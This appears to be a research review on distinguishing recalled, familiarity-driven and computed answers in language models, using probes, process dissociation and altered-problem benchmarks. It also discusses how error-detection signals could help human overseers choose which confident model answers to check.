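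The probe might be detecting familiarity rather than recall, since training would make the problems familiar as well as supply their answers. Schunn and colleagues addressed this problem in people by showing some problems repeatedly while giving little chance to learn the answers. A model could similarly be trained on a third group of problems that appear without answers. A probe that detects recall should separate this group from the memorised problems, but one that detects familiarity should not.

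Testing a probe on subjects left out of its training is easier, and would catch a probe that had learned the vocabulary of, say, school mathematics. But a probe could still pass by responding to phrases such as "how many", which occur in calculations on almost any subject. The test is therefore most informative when a text-only classifier is tested on the same questions.

Steering experiments need random directions for comparison, but these are easy to outperform. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users. It had a larger effect than any of the 320 random directions. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the one being tested, so most will have little effect on the same behaviour.

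Luo and colleagues also built 320 directions from the same pairs of examples, after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four had a larger effect than the real direction, which failed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. This comparison is harder to pass partly because some swapped directions closely resemble the real one; all four with larger effects had cosines of at least 0.80 with it. Researchers should therefore report how similar their comparison directions are to the one they are testing.

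A direction that steers a model well may not be the best one for detection, and vice versa. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment at several layers of several models. In 59 of 60 cases, the direction that best detected the property was not the one that best changed it. So Sahoo and colleagues' weak steering result is limited evidence against their probe, and Hong and colleagues' gains are limited evidence for theirs.

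The remaining problem is how to label the answers. Researchers could label an answer as computed if it changes to match a replaced intermediate result, rather than relying on the type of question. The model's answer changed in this way when Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. Changing the question is easier but gives a less direct label. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses small edits that change a problem's meaning, on the assumption that a model that has memorised the original answer will tend to repeat it. Experiments in which the familiar answer conflicts with the computed one extend this idea.

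Interventions can also show that a model isn't using information that a probe can read. In Merin's test with cities and capitals, Qwen2.5-7B used its representation of the country at the city's name. A probe could still identify the country at a later token with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing all the activations there did not change the answer to match the replacement.

Even an intervention needs a control for the inputs. On two-step arithmetic problems, Merin replaced the part of the activations that seemed to hold an intermediate result, and the model's answer changed to match the replacement in 28–35% of cases. That part overlapped with the representation of a digit copied from the question. After Merin removed the overlap, the rate fell to 1–3%, so most of the apparent evidence of computation had come from the copied digit.

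## Can the familiar answer be set against the computed one?

A model that gives 408 for 17 × 24 may have recalled the answer or computed it. Changing the question to 17 × 25 makes the two routes lead to different answers, so a reply of 408 suggests that the model recalled the familiar answer. Psychologists have long used conflicts like this to estimate how much each of two processes contributes to people's responses.

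### Jacoby's process dissociation procedure

A 1989 experiment, described in *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026), illustrates the idea. The psychologist Larry Jacoby and two colleagues had people read aloud 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and then told them that none of the names was famous. Later, they judged whether each name on a longer list was famous. Those who had read the original names while doing a second task called them famous more often than new, equally obscure names, while those who had paid full attention called them famous less often than the new ones.

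Reading a name makes it more familiar, which favours the answer "famous", but recollecting where the name came from favours "not famous". The errors therefore show how often familiarity acted without recollection to correct it.

In 1991, Jacoby turned this into a way of measuring both processes, by comparing a condition in which they lead to the same response with one in which they lead to different responses. For a language model, let C be the probability that it computes the right answer and F the probability that a familiar answer is available. Suppose the model gives the computed answer if it has one and falls back on the familiar answer if it doesn't. When the two answers agree, the model is right if either route works:

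P(correct) = C + F(1 − C)

When they conflict, it gives the familiar answer only if computation fails:

P(familiar answer) = F(1 − C)

C is the first rate minus the second. Suppose a model answers 80% of well-known problems correctly, and gives the old answer to 30% of them after someone changes a number in each. Then C is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and F is 0.30/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The equations also provide a way to test their assumptions. In the example, neither route works for 20% of the problems, so the model should give a wrong answer other than the old one to 20% of the altered problems and get the remaining 50% right. A very different result would mean that one of the assumptions is wrong. To check this, researchers have to count old answers separately from other errors, but many studies report only accuracy.

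F can include recalled answers as well as familiarity-driven ones. When a model gives the old answer to an altered problem, familiarity is driving it, because the model has no stored answer to the new question. When it gives that answer to the unchanged problem, it may be recalling it. The procedure can therefore estimate how often a model computes, but it can't separate the remaining answers into recalled and familiarity-driven ones.

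### Independence and equal processes

The equations assume that C and F are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to have a familiar answer whether or not it can compute the problem. That is doubtful, because easy problems may also be the most common in training text. Suppose C and F are both 0.8 for half the problems, and 0.2 and 0.4 for the other half. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the model now gets 74% of problems right when the familiar and computed answers agree, and gives the familiar answer on 24% of problems when they conflict. The equations still give the correct value for C, 0.50, but they give 0.48 for F instead of 0.60.

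Psychologists had a similar argument about people. Curran and Hintzman found that estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated, which seemed to show that the two are not independent. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over words or people can create such correlations. With a language model, researchers can reduce this problem by sampling many answers to each question and estimating C and F separately for each question.

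The procedure also assumes that C and F are the same in both conditions. Changing a number can make a problem harder, which lowers C, or less recognisable, which lowers F. F can also depend on what people expect. Lindsay and Jacoby applied the equations to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may name a different colour. When most words conflicted with their colours, the estimated influence of reading the word was 0.30, compared with 0.56 when most matched. The estimate for colour naming hardly changed (0.88 and 0.84). A model warned about trick questions might likewise rely less on familiar answers than it does in ordinary use.

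The calculation also assumes that the computed answer takes priority. If the model instead gave a familiar answer whenever it had one and computed only when it had none, the same rates of 0.80 and 0.30 would imply an F of 0.30 and a C of 0.71. Both versions predict that the model gets 50% of the altered problems right, so these rates can't distinguish between them.

People may produce a familiar answer and then check it. Curran and Hintzman found that longer study raised estimates of recollection but lowered those of familiarity, which makes little sense if the procedure separates the two properly. Jacoby suspected that their instructions had led people to write down the first word that came to mind and then check whether they recognised it. He got the same result with their instructions, but when he used ones that discouraged checking, the results fitted the assumption that recollection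 and familiarity are independent. A model that writes out its reasoning can also state a familiar answer and then check it, in which case familiarity and computation are no longer separate routes to the answer.

Despite these objections, the procedure has worked well with people. In a review of 20 studies, manipulations such as dividing attention changed estimated recollection by an average of 0.24 and estimated familiarity by 0.002. No known study has shown a comparable pattern in language models.

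### Changing one number

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* comes close to Jacoby's conflict condition because it counts how often models give a problem's old answer after the problem has changed. The researchers took school mathematics problems that three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 could answer without writing out any reasoning, then changed one number in each. On the English problems, the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters still gave the old answer 31%, 27% and 32% of the time. When the models could write out their reasoning, the rates fell to 25%, 16% and 20%.

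These rates probably overstate memorisation, because the scoring allowed ten attempts per problem and about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. They also can't be used in Jacoby's equations. The researchers kept only problems that the models had answered correctly, so accuracy on the originals is 100% by design, and the equations would give F = 1 for any model that ever repeated an old answer.

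### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and a short proof shows they can't. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet one of the 15 yellow ones, leaving every chameleon maroon.

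Four people marked the answers and noted when a model had repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong. If we count those repeats as familiar answers, we can test Jacoby's equations. The last column of the table shows the accuracy the equations predict on the altered puzzles, which is accuracy on the originals minus the rate of repeats.

| Model | Originals correct | Altered puzzles correct | Old solution repeated, answer wrong | Predicted accuracy on altered puzzles |
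|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 32% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 49% | 14% | 63% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 23% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 21% | 73% |

All four models did worse than predicted, though o1 came close. This is surprising because making a puzzle easier should raise C. One explanation is that the count of repeats leaves out wrong answers that borrowed only part of the old solution. Including these lowers the prediction for GPT-4o from 43% to 10%, below its actual score of 20%. The estimate of C therefore depends heavily on which answers count as familiar.

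A correct answer isn't always computed properly either. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 rightly answered yes, but only because it adapted the original proof and found that the proof no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour. It didn't notice that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

As a control, Malek and colleagues had 64 of the altered puzzles rewritten in unfamiliar settings, such as football fans who change teams. All nine models did better on these versions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. Familiar wording therefore lowers accuracy, but it can't explain all the errors, since o1 still failed 41% of these easy puzzles in unfamiliar wording. The rise for o3 is only about three puzzles, which is weak evidence about that model.

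### Do newer models still fail?

The largest failures come from a Chinese set of elementary problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) introduced the set, which pairs 158 text problems with versions that change a small but crucial condition. Accuracy often fell by more than 60% on the changed versions. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave these versions to ten reasoning models from that year. The models averaged 28%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 23%, o3 at 26% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31%.

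Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt included the correct answer. They conclude that models' memories are tied to final answers rather than to patterns of reasoning. But any system that can copy would do better when given the answer, whatever it had memorised. Some of the questions may be unclear. One asks how many corners a square has after losing a side, and at least in translation, it is hard to tell what losing a side means. The expected answer is four, but models tend to say five, which would be right if the square had lost a corner.

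More recent results are better. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, GPT-5 solved every modified problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed on five modified problems, improving on four. The results for Mistral Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B changed only for the worse. But the set is small, and the overall drop from 60.0% to 56.7% is not statistically significant.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the text coherent and the required reasoning the same. For reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and the drop was significant in every model. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but its accuracy still fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

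Yet old answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' errors on the changed reasoning questions. Replacing every name also removes the cues that would prompt the old answer, so the rate may be higher when some cues remain. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy was lowest with about half replaced and partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Counting old answers at the halfway point would better test whether models fall back on them.

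The results also cast doubt on the assumption that C stays the same. If familiar names help a model follow a text without supplying the answer, the model will compute less well when the names change. Comparing accuracy on original and altered problems would then overestimate how often the model had relied on memory.

Changing the rules of arithmetic creates a stronger conflict, because the numbers in the problem are still associated with the usual answer. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules and counts how often models still give the ordinary answer. Qwen2.5 32B began to adapt when given examples of the new rules, but it still gave the ordinary answer more often than expected by chance.

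Newer models seem less prone to repeating familiar answers, but the tests differ too much to measure a trend. None of these studies tested the flagship models that the leading laboratories released in late 2026.

### Problems with no question

Another way to look for memorised answers is to remove the question. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) deleted the last sentence of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One problem describes a man who buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The deleted sentence asks for his profit. Thirteen models still gave the expected answer to between 20% and 37% of the problems. GPT-4o did so for 36.6% and the newer o3 for 35.2%.

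Sun and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memory, partly because the correct answers used the same reasoning as before. But a reader who had never seen the house problem could guess that it asks about profit. The weakest model on the full problems, Gemma 2 2B, also had the lowest score without the question, as one would expect if models guess the question and then compute the answer. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by deleting the questions from newly written problems, which no model can have memorised.

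In another test, Sun and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences containing numbers. With the most insertions, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 93.9% for o3 and from 63.5% to 12.0% for Gemma 2 2B. The models often did calculations with the irrelevant numbers. In one case, o3 worked out the price of an unrelated purchase by adding a deposit of $1,100 to nine payments of $250. Sun and colleagues see this as a sign of memory, because the inserted sentences came from problems in which such totals were steps. However, adding up the payments is an obvious thing to do with those numbers, even without any memory of the problems.

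### Questions with a false premise

People can also give a familiar answer when they know better. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. In this effect, which psychologists call a semantic illusion, the familiar answer conflicts with a recalled fact rather than a computed answer. The logic is the same, because changing Noah to Moses in the question makes the familiar answer wrong.

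*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models with similar questions. One asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia church in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, gave the familiar kind of answer (here, Antoni Gaudí) to 72% of the questions. That result is weak evidence about current models.

Answering "Gaudí" also doesn't show that a model missed the error, since Gaudí did design the church and the model may have answered the question the user meant. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) uses a better design, warning the model that some questions contain a mistake and telling it to reply "wrong" to them. One of its questions calls Snoopy a cat. But as with the Stroop task, a warning may also reduce the influence of familiar answers.

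In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any confident error that a model corrects when the question or settings change without adding information. They call an error a confabulation if no such change produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty. They tested 30 rewordings of each question, though about ten were enough for fairly stable labels.

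Asking a question in many wordings is a practical way to find out whether a model can produce the right answer at all, but a single success could be a lucky guess. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time, the chance of at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. For a typical question labelled a semantic illusion, the two main models were right on only 17% and 13% of the rewordings. Some of the errors labelled semantic illusions may therefore have involved no stored fact.

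### Tracing wrong tokens to the training data

Altered problems can show that a model relied on something familiar, but not where in its reasoning it did so. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to locate this reliance with a method called STIM. They used OLMo 2 13B, an open model with searchable training text.

For each token in a step of written reasoning, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable choices. It then counts how often each choice follows the immediately preceding words in the training text. The local memorisation score is the rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities. A score near 1 means that the model's ranking of the choices nearly matches their ranking by frequency in the training text. Two other scores use words from the question and from earlier in the model's answer.

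For example, the model gave the wrong count for a fruit in a list, writing "appearing 5 times". The wrong "5" had a local score of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for earlier parts of the answer and 0.03 for the question. The model seems to have written a common phrase instead of reporting a count.

Li and colleagues used one model to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution and another to mark the wrong tokens within that step. In ordinary mathematics word problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of wrong tokens. When they made the numbers larger, changed them to decimals or wrote them in binary, accuracy on the problems fell from 82% to 26%, and the share of wrong tokens with the local score highest fell to 47%.

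The 67% figure doesn't mean that memorised phrases caused two-thirds of the errors, because one of the three scores has to be the highest for every token, even if memorisation played no part. A language model's probabilities should also follow the frequencies in its training text when it is right. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than faulty ones in ordinary problems but lower scores in the altered problems, so a high score is a sign of error only when the problem is unusual.

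STIM was somewhat useful for finding the error within a step already known to be faulty. Across all tasks, the token with the highest score was wrong about 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for a token chosen at random. But the evidence is correlational, because Li and colleagues did not change what the model had memorised to see whether the wrong tokens changed too. They repeated the main analyses only on a smaller OLMo 2 model. Outsiders also can't use the method on models whose training data is secret.

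### A proposed experiment for probes

No known study combines a probe with process dissociation. The following experiment is a proposal for doing so.

A researcher would generate 40,000 short word problems from templates with random names and numbers, such as how many candles Priya needs to fill 17 boxes of 24. The model should be able to solve about half of them without writing out steps. The researcher would then train it on the answers to a randomly chosen half of the problems, so that topic and wording can't reveal which ones are familiar.

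The researcher would also make an altered version of every problem by changing one number. In the trained half, the original problems serve as Jacoby's agreement condition and the altered ones as his conflict condition. Altered versions from the untrained half would show how often the model gives the original answer by accident.

Accuracy on the untrained problems directly estimates C, because the model has no memorised answers to them. It would also show which route takes priority. With the rates from the earlier example, accuracy on untrained problems should be about 50% if the computed answer takes priority and 71% if the familiar answer does. The researcher would have to measure this accuracy after training, since practice on 20,000 answers may improve the model's arithmetic in general.

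Next, the researcher would train a probe on the activations at the end of the question to separate problems the model was trained on from those it was not. Half of the problems would be used to train the probe and the other half to test it, with different templates in each half. The model should see some problems only once or twice during training, so that the probe does not reach a perfect AUROC, which would leave the ROC curve with no shape to study.

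The researcher would then fit both the dual-process and the unequal-variance model to the probe's curve. The hit rates these models predict can differ by only about two percentage points, but with 10,000 trained problems in the test set, the standard error would be below 0.5 points. The better fit would help show whether the signal is graded for all trained problems or absent for some of them, but not whether the language model uses the signal.

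To test that, the researcher would remove the probe's direction from the activations. If a is the list of activations and u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, then:

new activations = a − (a · u)u

Here a · u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. The table shows the expected results for the earlier example, assuming computed answers take priority. The last three columns show the results if removing the direction lowers F from 0.6 to 0.2, lowers C from 0.5 to 0.25, or damages both routes (F = 0.3 and C = 0.25).

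| Result | Before | Lower F | Lower C | Both lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained problems, correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Altered trained problems, old answer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Altered trained problems, correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Untrained problems, correct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the direction carries only familiarity, removing it should make old answers rarer while accuracy on untrained problems stays the same. A drop in old answers alone would not show this, because it also happens when the removal damages both routes. Removing random directions, and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels, would help show whether the effect is specific to the familiarity direction. The researcher could also disrupt the attention heads that bring the numbers to the end of the question. That should lower C and make old answers more common, which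 would complete the double dissociation.

The experiment should include both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because they may handle familiar material differently. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) found that disabling attention heads that look up earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the effect of repetition in base models but not in instruction-tuned ones. However, those repetitions were in the prompt, while the familiar problems in the proposed experiment are stored in the weights.

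The probe might also separate the two halves well even though removing its direction changes none of the four rates. The model would then carry a trace of having seen the problems but not rely on that direction to answer them, and the probe's score would be poor evidence that a particular answer was familiarity-driven.

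## What would such a signal tell an overseer about a confident answer?

Suppose a probe could show perfectly whether a model had recalled an answer, computed it, or given it because something in the question was familiar. An overseer deciding which confident answers to check would still not know which were right, because each route produces both correct answers and errors.

| Route | Right answer | Wrong answer |
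|---|---|---|
| Familiarity-driven | "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, guessed from her name | "Sweden" for an author with a Swedish name who was born in Chicago |
| Recalled | "Sweden" for Lindgren, from a stored association | The name of a chief executive who left after the model's training ended |
| Computed | 408 for 17 × 24 | 398 for 17 × 24, after adding 340 and 68 wrongly |

Knowing whether an answer came from familiarity or computation helps an overseer only if one produces more errors than the other. Recognizing a name doesn't guarantee accuracy, since even a small model can separate famous people from invented ones almost perfectly while getting facts about the famous ones wrong. A faulty step in a computed answer doesn't establish that the final answer is wrong either. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), five models reasoned from context that contained planted errors. A probe detected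 those errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested how well internal signals separate correct answers from two kinds of error. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They left out facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. LLaMA completed 3,506 of the prompts correctly.

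They sorted the errors by how much each one depended on the person's name. For each prompt, they blocked attention from the name to the later words and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

shift = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, M is their average, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In bits, the shift runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If one word's probability falls from 90% to 10% and a second word's rises from 10% to 90%, the shift is 0.53. If the first word's probability falls only to 80% and the second's rises to 20%, the shift is about 0.01.

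The cut-off was the average shift among correct answers. Errors with a larger shift count as association-driven, because the name strongly influenced the answer, and errors with a smaller shift count as unassociated. LLaMA made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A typical association-driven error is "Chicago" as the birthplace of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near that city in training text. "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing useful, is a typical unassociated error.

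Association-driven errors don't fit neatly into one row of the table above. Some may come from false facts the model has stored. In the Obama example, the model retrieves a real association but uses it to answer the wrong question. The answer is still familiarity-driven because the model never retrieves his birthplace. The association can mislead people too. Cheang and colleagues give "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a correct answer, although he taught there and studied elsewhere.

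Inside the model, association-driven errors looked much like correct answers. Disrupting the activations at the name or at the end of the prompt affected both similarly. In both cases, the model also concentrated its probability on a few words, so it would have seemed confident. For unassociated errors, it spread its probability over many possible answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested several ways of telling errors from correct answers. The table shows their AUROCs. The first three rows are probes, and the others are signals that don't require access to activations.

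| Signal | LLaMA, association-driven | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, association-driven | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
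| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, the probes and the two simple signals detected unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but association-driven errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. Sampling several answers had the same weakness, because a strong association tends to produce the same wrong answer each time.

The high scores for unassociated errors may partly reflect fame. Page views alone reached 0.87, so a probe that registered only how well known a person was could come close to the best result. The comparison group is also mixed. The cut-off was the average shift among correct answers, so many of them must have fallen below it, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. Cheang and colleagues sorted only the errors, so they did not measure how well a probe separates recalled answers from correct guesses.

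They also trained LLaMA to refuse, first by pairing 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and leaving 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new prompts of the unassociated kind. When they used association-driven errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind. The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the association-driven errors and 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate those two groups.

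### What a perfect recall detector would let through

Cheang and colleagues report figures that can test a filter meant as a safeguard, one that passes recalled answers and rejects the rest. For the most popular of three groups of people, LLaMA's answers were 52% correct, 14% association-driven errors and 34% unassociated errors.

Suppose every correct answer was recalled and association-driven errors look exactly like recall. A perfect recall detector would then pass 66 of 100 answers, and 14 of those 66 (21%) would be wrong. The table compares this detector with others on the same 100 answers.

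| Detector | Correct answers passed | Association-driven errors passed | Unassociated errors passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 14 | 34 | 48% |
| Perfect recall detector | 52 | 14 | 0 | 21% |
| Detector as accurate as the LLaMA probe | 48 | 13 | 5 | 27% |
| Detector with the sorting cut-off | 26 | 14 | 0 | 35% |

The third row uses a threshold at which the probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. This row assumes that the probe flags association-driven errors as rarely as correct answers, which fits the refusal results, and that it works equally well for popular people. The last row assumes that half of the correct answers depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. A detector that required this much dependence would discard half of the correct answers and keep all the association-driven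 errors.

The filter more than halves the error rate, but an overseer who trusted every answer that passed would still be wrong to trust one in five. Improving the detector can't fix this, because the remaining errors come from the same process as the correct answers. The share would differ for other models and questions, and the same calculation for LLaMA over all 12,293 prompts gives 29%.

### Choosing what to check

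The signal is more useful for deciding which answers to check first. If an overseer has time to check 34 of the 100 answers, they would find about 16 errors by choosing at random. If they instead checked the 34 answers that a perfect recall detector rejects, all 34 would be wrong.

When the overseer could check everything, the decision depends on costs. If a check always finds and corrects an error, an answer is worth checking when:

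chance of an error × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

Every rejected answer in the example is wrong, so those are worth checking whenever missing an error is worse than doing one check. The passed answers are wrong 21% of the time, so they are worth checking only when missing an error is worse than doing about 4.7 checks. Between those two thresholds, the overseer should check only the rejected answers. If the answers concern drug doses, for example, missing an error is probably far worse than doing five checks, so the overseer should check every answer and the detector would save no work.

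Knowing whether an answer came from familiarity or computation could also help an overseer choose how to check it. The easiest check is to ask the model to try again. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge its own answers and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its endorsement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

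Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.61. Stated confidence and token probabilities combined scored 0.48, no better than chance. Of these signals, only the probe helps an overseer decide which answers to send back, but an overseer relying on it would often choose badly. For factual questions, looking the answer up is safer.

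### Adding sampled agreement and stated confidence

An overseer may already have other evidence, such as how confident the model says it is or whether repeated samples agree. A probe is worth adding only if it contributes something new. To measure this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the text of the question and answer, token scores, agreement between samples and stated confidence into a single error detector. They then calculated:

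gain = AUROC(detector with activations) − AUROC(detector without them)

In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to give the catalogue number of a described cyberattack technique or software weakness. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. Adding activations to the detector's inputs improved the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, and Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector also had the full text of the response.

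The gain seems modest for written reasoning too. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only the text.

A model's confidence signal may also fail when its recall does. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether eight models would answer correctly, then disabled or restored parts of each model. On questions that mostly required recall, the same interventions tended to change both the model's accuracy and the probe's confidence. But a confidence signal can still be informative when the answer is wrong. When Gemma gave a wrong answer in the self-checking experiment, its stated confidence predicted whether it would later reject the answer (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did not (0.48).

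Other models can provide a more independent check. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a predictor based on the consensus of several models identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for agreement among 20 samples from one model and 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on activations. But models that learn from similar text are likely to share some misleading associations, so a common error could pass this check too. Agreement among one model's samples also revealed little about why an answer was wrong, since it barely distinguished between the different memory states behind the failures (AUROC 0.46 to 0.66).

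### When models don't act on the signal

The simplest safeguard would be for a model to decline a question when its activations show that it can't answer, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often fails to do so. A probe of its activations separated 2,338 answerable questions from 1,031 unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, where chance is 50%. The model itself declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer.

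The probe's accuracy probably overstates how well the model detects unanswerable questions. The answerable questions came from existing sets such as TriviaQA, while the unanswerable ones included hypothetical questions, matters of opinion and predictions about the future, so a probe could separate many of them by their wording. Replying to an unanswerable question also isn't always a mistake, since a model can reasonably discuss a matter of opinion. The gap is real, but the 97.4% and 24.4% figures don't measure it precisely.

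*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in a safety-critical task. A probe separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, and the paper puts the gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour at 53 percentage points. That gap appears to be the AUROC minus the share of hazards the model detected (65 of 144, or 45%). The AUROC and the detection rate measure different things, because an AUROC covers all thresholds while the model's answers reflect only one.

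The most successful steering method corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but caused it to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed nothing, although the researchers had found 3,695 features associated with hazards.

Models make some use of their internal signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. The model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than question difficulty did. Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered towards high confidence.

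But this confidence is only loosely related to correctness. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59. Giving GPT-4o the option to abstain reduced its wrong answers per 100 questions from 36 to 13, but also reduced its correct answers from 64 to 30.

Telling a model what threshold to use also works imperfectly. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given percentage. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. An overseer who has chosen a threshold based on how bad errors would be would do better to apply it to a measured score than to put it in the prompt.

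### Training models to report what they know

Another approach is to train the model to give a more informative report. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It turns the internal signal of whether a question is answerable into an explicit decision to answer or abstain, then trains the model to follow that decision. The trained models were better at choosing when to answer, without refusing too often.

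Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave models each trivia question in one prompt and asked in another whether they knew the answer. A model that answered yes to the second prompt earned two points if its trivia answer was correct and none if it was wrong. A model that answered no earned one point either way. The researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

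To measure how informative the reports were, they used a version of d′:

type-2 d′ = z(share of correct answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

Here "yes" means the model said it knew the answer. The table includes three commercial models that the researchers tested but did not train.

| Model | Type-2 d′ | Accuracy | Wrong when it said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 36% | 54% |
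| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 1.02 | 51% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 0.94 | 61% | 27% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.94 | 85% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 93% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | 93% | 4% |

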